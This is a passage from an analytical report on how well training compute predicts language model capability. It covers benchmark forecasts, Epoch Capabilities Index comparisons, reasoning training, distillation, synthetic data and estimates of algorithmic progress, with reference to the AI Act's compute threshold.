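| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Predicting from compute gave an error 50% larger than predicting from the general score. An error of 10 points is often enough to confuse two quite different models. For example, Llama 3.1 70B, trained with nearly nine times the compute of Llama 3.1 8B, beats it by 9 points on GPQA and by 15 on MMLU-Pro.

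The comparison isn't entirely fair to compute, because the general score and the Elo rating are available only after people have used the finished model. Of the four predictors, a forecaster could know only compute and release date beforehand, and compute was clearly the better of those two for an arbitrary model.

The result changed when Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast only the leading models. They counted a model as leading if no model with less compute (or, when they used dates, no earlier model) had a higher score. They made some forecasts directly. In others they first predicted the general score or the Elo rating, and then derived the benchmark score from that. The errors, again in percentage points, were:

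| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute had a slight advantage in the direct forecasts, but release date did better in both kinds of two-step forecast and gave the best result overall. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date reflects both the growth in compute and the improvement in methods. A compute figure doesn't reflect the improvement in methods. Release date is probably a poor predictor for models in general, because developers release strong and weak models at the same time. Meta, for example, released the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 on the same day. Limiting the comparison to leading models excludes the weak ones.

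The evidence for this ranking of methods is limited. Few models counted as leading, and some of the test periods lasted only about two months. Some of the scores also look wrong. In the published data, Qwen2.5 72B solves 1% of the hardest MATH problems, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B solves 17%. This is more likely because Qwen didn't give its answers in the expected format than because it is worse at mathematics. Errors like this make every predictor look worse, possibly by different amounts.

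The team later forecast the abilities of agents from dates instead of compute, because developers no longer disclosed compute for most leading models. They used dates to predict Elo ratings, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. For January 2026, they forecast that agents would fix 54% of the software bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools and prompts, and 87% with the best available. On the security challenges of Cybench, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

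The gap between 54% and 87% reflects differences the team had already seen in a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs with their simple tools and 62% with the best publicly known ones, though its training compute was the same both times. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the effect of letting models reason for longer before answering.

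### Pairs of models

Individual models can fall far from the average trend. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI finds that scores rise by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. (Below that, most models barely beat guessing, and some do worse because they misunderstand the format.) Epoch AI estimates that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, used 1.0 × 10²⁴. On the trend, GPT-4 would score 16 points higher than DeepSeek-V2, but it scored 9 points lower, at 33% to DeepSeek-V2's 42%. The estimate of GPT-4's compute is rough, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but even the bottom of that range is eight times DeepSeek-V2's compute.

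The compute of Llama 3.1 405B is much better known. DeepSeek released its V3 model five months later, and its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used for Llama. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond and 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 51.1% and 73.3% for Llama. DeepSeek has an interest in a flattering comparison, but its figures for Llama agree with those that Meta and Epoch AI published. Llama exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and V3 does not, although V3 scored higher on both tests.

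In both pairs, the newer model beat the older one, as is usual. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, also notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older ones trained with the same compute. But models of about the same age and compute also differ in performance.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index against compute

The ECI makes recent models easier to compare because it doesn't depend on any single test. Epoch AI includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks, gives harder benchmarks more influence, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If a model can reason for longer or shorter periods, Epoch AI uses its best result on each benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 7 points corresponds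 to about six months of progress at the frontier.

These are twelve models from 2025 and January 2026 for which Epoch AI gives both an ECI and a compute estimate, in order of compute:

| Model | Release | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
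| GLM-4.6 | Sep 2025 | open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 141.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | Dec 2025 | open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Jul 2025 | open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | Sep 2025 | closed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 144.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
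| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |

Across these twelve models, the correlation between ECI and the logarithm of compute is about 0.42. In 38 pairs, one model used at least twice as much compute as the other. The model with more compute had the higher ECI in 25 of those pairs, or 66%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

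The eight open models were trained with between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, yet their ECIs span more than 7 points. Part of this spread comes from progress during the eight months between the oldest and newest models. GLM-4.7, for example, scores 3 points higher than GLM-4.6, which the same company released three months earlier and which has the same estimated compute. But Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scores 5 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, even though the two came out within two weeks of each other and used almost equal compute.

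Some of these differences may be noise. Epoch AI puts the ECI of gpt-oss-120b between 135 and 148 and that of Qwen3-235B between 142 and 153, so the ranges overlap from 142 to 148. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do so more aggressively. If so, the ECI would overstate the open models' abilities, and compute would predict ability somewhat better than these figures suggest.

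The largest mismatch is between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Grok 4 scores 1 point higher but used an estimated 119 times as much compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it were too high by a factor of 31, Epoch AI's margin for its least certain figures, Grok 4 would still have used nearly four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2. Grok 4 also used an estimated 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scores higher. The compute estimates for both of these models are speculative, however, so it is uncertain which used more.

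Compute estimates are scarcest for the strongest models. Epoch AI's table, which includes models released up to May 2026, lists ten closed models with an ECI above 155, including GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark. Epoch AI gives no training compute for any of them. According to a comment under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data is much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

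Adding the ten missing models would raise the correlation if they all used far more compute than the models in the table above, and lower it if some of them reached their scores with modest amounts. Most of what outsiders know about compute and capability comes from open models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, while the AI Act's extra duties apply to models above that amount.

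## Why equal pretraining compute yields unequal capability

Developers can make a model more capable without adding to its pretraining compute. They can choose better training text, train the model further on reasoning problems, teach it with a stronger model's output, or let it work longer and with better tools after training. Some of these methods take a lot of compute that isn't included in pretraining figures, and others take almost none.

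### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards instead of imitating examples. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

In a common version of reasoning training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and the training program compares each solution's reward with their average. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, and correct solutions earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below, and the program raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reasoning training therefore works only if the pretrained model can already solve such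 problems sometimes.

Training a model to reason after pretraining can raise its scores greatly. In 2025, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest MATH problems, while o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on the MATH problems. The researchers estimated that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. In the trend described in the previous section, GPQA Diamond scores rise by 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so a 29-point gain would take about 260 times the compute. But OpenAI has not confirmed o1's base model or its compute, and some of the gain comes from o1 writing much more before it answers.

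DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 model. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from about 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining.

That estimate is probably too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the RL stage as 100,000 hours on NVIDIA's H800 chip, or 3.75% of the pretraining total, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1?* puts at about 2.66 million hours. The published costs also suggest a lower figure. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the finished R1 model cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model. If the H800 has the same peak speed as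 the H100, 100,000 hours at 30–50% utilisation come to 1.1–1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 3–5% of V3's pretraining compute, or about twice that if the chips worked in an 8-bit format. A lower estimate would make the gain per FLOP even larger than Epoch AI thought.

### How large this stage has become

Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Leaving post-training out of a model's total compute therefore lowered the total by about 1%.

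Reasoning training's share of compute grew quickly after that. OpenAI said it used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* interprets this figure as referring only to reasoning training. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. If reasoning compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every three to five months, it matches pretraining compute in six to ten months. After that, it can grow no faster than the developer's total compute budget.

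Cursor, which makes a code editor, appears to have spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Cursor built the next version, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Moonshot confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base model, according to Digital Applied (2026).

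Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. If Robinson's ratio refers to FLOP, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ in total, more than twice the threshold. However, the ratio comes from a single social-media post and doesn't show how much of the additional compute went to RL. Cursor continued the pretraining before starting large-scale RL, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

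This compute was also spread over several companies. Moonshot pretrained the base model, and Cursor accessed it through an RL and inference platform hosted by Fireworks AI. An inspector who checked only one company's records could easily miss most of the compute.

### Whether the returns follow a scaling law

Khatri and colleagues found that scores during reasoning training follow an S-shaped curve:

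R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute C, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the share it would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 25%, A is 61%, C_mid is 4,000 chip-hours and B is 1. The model then solves 43% of the problems after 4,000 chip-hours, 58% after 40,000 and 61% after 400,000, so the first tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points and the second adds 3.

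A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 chip-hours held up to 45,000. These extrapolations cover a factor of two or three, far less than the thousandfold extrapolations developers have made from pretraining runs.

The ceiling also depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better on small budgets did worse on large ones. Model size matters too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the mixture-of-experts model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. RL compute alone could not have predicted any of these differences.

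Improvement in the training subject is also a poor guide to improvement in other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Curves fitted early in training also predicted later scores better for some training problems and test subjects than for others.

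Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found scaling laws that held over a longer range of compute in two video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they predicted the performance of game-playing agents with up to 100 times the compute of the agents used to fit the laws. The average game score was too erratic to extrapolate, so they used an Elo rating based on how often one agent outscored another. But in one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue that reinforcement learning tasks in general need not follow scaling laws.

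### Pretraining still matters after RL

If reasoning training adds so much, pretraining compute might seem to lose its value as a predictor. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that it can keep that value, provided the amount of RL is known as well. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their law is:

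R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles that a model solves at the first attempt, C_RL is its RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at C_ref and depends only on the pretraining loss, L. The function g gives how many points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens, D, and more weakly with the number of parameters, N. More pretraining therefore raises a model's score at a given amount of RL and increases the gain from further RL.

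The rank correlation between pretraining loss and score was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than it predicted scores before any. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics. These experiments are tiny compared with frontier models, and each used a fixed recipe. Still, they suggest that reasoning training reduces forecast accuracy most when models receive different or unknown amounts of it.

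Developers have reason to devote different amounts of compute to RL. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also finds that pretraining should get the largest share, but that the best share for RL first rises and then falls as the budget grows. Because there is no agreed rule for the split, models with the same total compute for pretraining and RL can be quite different.

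Developers also divide the RL budget in different ways. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) lists four options: a larger model, more attempts at each problem, more learning from those attempts, and better feedback. Checking only the final answer takes little compute but gives little information. A separate reward model can judge the intermediate steps, but the developer must train and run it. Compute figures usually exclude the compute this requires, even though OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to a general-purpose verifier.

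### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, but Epoch AI believes GPT-5 took less compute to train. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times more compute than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

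GPT-4.5 was about as good as its pretraining compute implied. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow derived a trend from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, was on or above it. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three times GPT-5's total. But OpenAI had already found a way to improve its models with much less compute. Its o1 model, released two months before GPT-4.5, had an ECI of 142.3.

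Epoch AI uses round numbers to illustrate how reasoning training can reduce the pretraining a model needs. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older kinds of post-training. If it spent the $2 million on reasoning training instead, it could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

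OpenAI could in principle have given a model the size of GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as GPT-5, but Epoch AI thought the necessary experiments would have taken too much time and compute while competitors were catching up. It therefore regarded GPT-5 as an exception and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the claim is right, models with identical pretraining compute have ECIs of 129.8 (GPT-4o's November 2024 version), 142.3 (o1), 146.8 (o3) and 150.0 (GPT-5). That 20-point spread is nearly three times the spread among the eight open models of similar compute in the previous section.

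DeepSeek's models differ less, with R1 at an ECI of 139.3 and its base model, V3, at 136.5. However, Epoch AI scored an updated version of V3 that came out two months after R1, and DeepSeek may have used what it learned from R1 to improve that version.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also depends on whether one counts only the final training runs, as Epoch AI does, or includes the experiments that help make a final run efficient. OpenAI was projected to spend about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. In a separate analysis of OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, Epoch AI found that final runs made up only a small share of research compute spending at all three.

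### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher. Ordinary text shows the student only one next token at each point, but a teacher can give it a probability for every possible token. After "she ordered a cup of", for example, the student learns at once that "tea" and "coffee" are likely and "gravel" is not. These probabilities make each training token more informative.

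DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of BERT's training compute. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

The compute behind a student model includes training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the probabilities. According to Epoch AI and its co-authors, rules based on compute typically count only the student's training. But running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. Running a teacher takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training a student takes about 6. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student and processes all of the student's training text, running the teacher takes 20/6, or about 3.3, times as much compute as training the student.

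Adding the teacher's training compute to each student's total creates a different problem, because it counts the same compute repeatedly. If a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher and 10²⁴ to train each of ten students, every student would count as a model of just over 10²⁶ FLOP. The ten figures would add up to about nine times the compute the developer used.

Distillation can also replace most of the compute for reasoning training. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had only 90 steps of RL, each with 8 attempts at 64 problems. Epoch AI estimates, based on roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, that this took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, developed from Llama 3.1 405B, took about 10²³ FLOP of RL, less than 1% of the original model's pretraining compute, and scored about as well as R1 and o1. Both companies had first trained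 their models on written-out reasoning, much of it from other reasoning models. Microsoft used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini and NVIDIA used reasoning from R1, so other companies had already done much of the RL that produced the ability.

### Synthetic data and the choice of text

Synthetic data is text that one model generates for training another. It passes on ability in much the same way as distillation, but through finished text instead of probabilities. Microsoft relied heavily on synthetic data, generated mainly by GPT-4o, to train phi-4. Phi-4 has an ECI of 130.8, against 127.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, though the margins of error overlap widely. Phi-4 used far less training compute. With only 14 billion parameters, it would have had to process about 450 trillion tokens to match Llama's compute, 29 times as many as Llama did.

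Rules differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The AI Act includes it, but President Biden's executive order on AI, now revoked, did not, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates. For phi-4, generating the text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case, so the choice of rule changes the figure only modestly. The compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o probably matters far more to phi-4's ability, and counting the compute for generating text doesn't capture it.

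Newer ways of using models to prepare training material are harder to classify, because it is often unclear whether the compute this takes belongs in the trained model's total. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to create practice environments, including tools, tasks and grading rules. Developers also use models to filter existing text or add missing steps to mathematics problems.

Selecting better training text can improve a model's capabilities even without generating new text. The compute formula 6ND counts tokens regardless of their content. Krajewski and colleagues' models, for example, scored above chance on mathematics and code only after training on a mixture that included both.

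The choice of problems in RL has a similar effect. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems and trained Qwen for the same number of steps, it improved at programming. On a set of contest problems, with many attempts at each, one of the two trained versions solved more than the base model and the other solved fewer. Measuring compute more precisely wouldn't reveal these differences.

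### After training ends

A user can also spend more compute when running a model, most simply by letting it try a problem many times. Cheng and colleagues tested the pretrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a task called BoxNet. It succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts but solved 34.0% of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each.

If the chance of success had been 3.8% on every problem, 1,024 independent attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model evidently had almost no chance on most problems and a small but useful chance on others, so more attempts can't always make up for a weaker model. Extra attempts also help only if the user can tell which one worked. But they take far less compute than training. With up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, the limit Cheng and colleagues normally used, 1,024 attempts take at most about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of 10²⁴.

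These results also bear on whether reasoning training creates new abilities or brings out existing ones. On most of the mathematics tests, the RL-trained models did better than the base model on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. RL had apparently made some good approaches more common and others rarer. In a sample of 3,840 answers from the RL-trained Qwen, only 12.7% used an approach absent from 16 base-model answers to the same question. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, RL mostly reinforced good moves on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it also raised the probability of correct moves that had previously been below 5%.

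The gains that take the least compute come from elicitation, which includes further tuning, prompts and tools. Training Qwen on mathematics raised its success on single attempts at BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9%, even though BoxNet tests a different subject. By the usual formulas, the 200 training steps took at most about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The same training lowered Gemma's score on single attempts, so the effect is hard to predict. If another company does the tuning, the original developer's compute figure will not include it.

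Tools can add as much as training does. Epoch AI and its co-authors found that o3 did much better with tools than without, and they cite Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude to programming tools and outside data. As the previous section described, better tools and prompts raised the share of software bugs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed from about 33% to 62%. Cursor trains Composer with RL in the same software environment that its customers use. This RL counts toward training compute, but its benefit depends on the tools.

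Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the AI Act's threshold and the earlier American one apply only to training compute. A model's compute figure therefore stays the same whether a user gives it one attempt at a problem or a thousand.

The gains in the table come from different tests and partly overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Cause | Typical size | Would a verified compute figure include it? |
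|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | GPQA Diamond from 48% to 77% (GPT-4o to o1); AIME 2024 from 10% to 71% (R1-Zero) | Only if it covers post-training |
| Distillation | 97% of the teacher's performance for 3% of its training compute (DistilBERT) | The student's training, but usually not the teacher's |
| Synthetic data | Gain not measured separately; generation took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget | Generation counts under the AI Act, but not in Epoch AI's estimates |
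| Choice of training text | From chance to solving many problems in mathematics and code | The amount of text, but not its quality |
| Inference compute | BoxNet from 3.8% to 34.0% with 1,024 attempts | No |
| Tools and prompts | Software bugs fixed from 33% to 62% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | No |
| Further tuning | BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% (Qwen), but a lower score for Gemma | Only if it covers all later training, including by other companies |

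## How the compute needed for a given capability falls over time

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though the term covers better training text as well as better methods. To measure it, they fix a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8, and DeepSeek-V2, released almost 14 months later, has 125.5. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2. By these estimates, the compute needed for this level of capability fell 21-fold in that time, or about 14-fold a year. This rate is very uncertain. The 90% range for GPT-4's compute gives rates from 6-fold to 27-fold a year, and the margin of error on each ECI score spans more than 10 points.

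### Tracking the most efficient models

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made this kind of comparison systematically in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took most compute figures from Epoch AI. For each of several score levels, he listed the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025.

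At the median capability level, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. Scher's average, which gave more weight to the levels he considered better supported, was 57-fold a year.

The estimated yearly reduction in compute for individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The highest figure comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. A commenter on his post objected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely considered inefficient for their time. When Scher excluded both models, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the wide spread between levels made the method unreliable.

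Yearly rates are especially hard to estimate from short intervals. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, matched it with a fifth of the compute. They note that carelessly extrapolating this to a full year would give a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million. Their own estimates, from tracking the most efficient models, range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

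Scher also used each reasoning model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so extra inference compute offsets some of the saving in training compute. In one of his comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

### Fitting a formula to many models

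The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models, with a term for time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and treated newer models as if they were larger and had trained on more text:

L = A / (N × e^(gT))^α + B / (D × e^(hT))^β

T is the time in years since a reference date, and the constants g and h determine how fast better methods stretch each parameter and each token. (The formula has no loss floor because the data were too noisy to estimate one.)

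Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the rates at which better methods raise the value of each add together. If the value of a parameter doubles every 24 months and the value of a token doubles every 12 months, the value of compute grows by 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8 of a doubling each month, so it doubles every 8 months.

The data covered the losses of 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell 2.7-fold each year, usually rounded to 3-fold, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. According to Epoch AI's review of such estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate but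 widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

This study covers only pretraining, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before, so a rate estimated from older models may be too low for recent ones.

*A Rosetta Stone* uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Its capability score, S, is the basis of the ECI, and Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated it for 179 models from 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

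S = k × ln C + b

Here C is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. An increase in b raises the score as much as multiplying C by e^(increase/k). Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, each year's rise had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The least reliable part of this estimate is k, which measures how much scores rise with compute and comes from only 12 models in three families (Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). The smaller k is, the more of the improvement in scores must come from better methods. A yearly rise of 0.3 in b, which measures the contribution of those methods, is equivalent to 4.5 times the compute if k is 0.20, the value for Llama 2, but 12 times if k is 0.12, the value for Llama 3.1. Taking all the uncertainty into account, Ho, Denain and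 colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 1 (no progress) and 50 each year.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Loss on two kinds of text | About 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3, later widened to 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Score combined from 38 benchmarks | About 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
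| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* (2025) | Average of ten benchmarks | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted) | 2 to 200, around Scher's own best guess of 20 |

These three estimates are not fully independent, because all of them come largely from public models and two rely on Epoch AI's compute figures. Developers may train newer models for the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is in all three. The formulas also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI's review, a critic calculated that, because of this error, the estimated rate could be as much as nine times faster than the true one.

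Still, other evidence supports a rate of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates from this that the compute needed for a given capability falls 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's reviewer estimated 10-fold, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

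### Catching up and moving ahead

The 3-fold and 60-fold estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Scher asked how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Developers trying to build the world's best model care more about how much capability they can gain from better methods with the compute they have.

Catching up with the leading models is probably easier than advancing beyond them. A follower can train on the leader's output, may learn which methods the leader used, and knows that the goal is achievable. But training on another model's output, called distillation, doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best available teacher. A 60-fold yearly gain in compute efficiency for followers therefore doesn't imply the same gain for leaders.

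Progress at the frontier is also harder to measure, because nobody has tested how much compute it would take to match the best model of 2025 using 2023 methods. Researchers can only train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate to larger ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a larger factor at larger scales. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. According to Epoch AI's review, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold reduction. Most of this came from the transformer itself and from Hoffmann and colleagues' better division of compute between parameters and training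 text.

If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas at ever larger scales, and a single yearly rate cannot describe both small and large models. But the result depends on extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude, and the experiments didn't test improvements in data or post-training.

*A Rosetta Stone* tried to measure the frontier by leaving out distilled models. Including them changed its estimate from 6-fold to 5-fold. This is only weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model and the paper therefore could not separate the two groups cleanly.

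### How a compute figure ages

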